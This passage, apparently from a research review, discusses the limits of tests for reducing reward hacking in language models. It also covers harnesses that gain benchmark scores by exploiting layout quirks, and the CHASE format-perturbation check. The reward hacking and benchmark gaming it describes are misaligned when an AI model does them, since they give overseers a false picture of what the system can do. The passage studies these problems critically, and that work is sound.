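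None of the tests covers long autonomous tasks. Chen and colleagues say that harder failures may appear only over days of such work, and that they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A model that stops exploiting rewards in text adventures and five-turn conversations may still do so while writing and running code. The held-out tests are therefore evidence of some transfer to new settings, but not to those where reward hacking could do the most damage.

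### Shortcuts in the program around a model

A developer can also introduce a shortcut without changing the model. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. Some developers now have another model rewrite the harness repeatedly to raise a benchmark score. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the new harness may exploit patterns specific to the benchmark, such as where its documents state the units for a table. Held-out tasks don't reveal this, because they use documents with the same layout.

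The CHASE method changes a benchmark's format while keeping the tasks and answers the same, then checks how much of a harness's improvement remains. On 21 programming tasks, a harness from a rival method gained 8.57 points over the original harness. The gain fell to 3.81 points when the format of the task descriptions and the order of fields in tool outputs changed. A harness that CHASE had developed against such changes kept 10.48 of its 11.43 points. The figures are all multiples of 1/105, which would fit five attempts at each task. If so, the rival lost the equivalent of five successful attempts and CHASE lost one, so the comparison rests on very few results.
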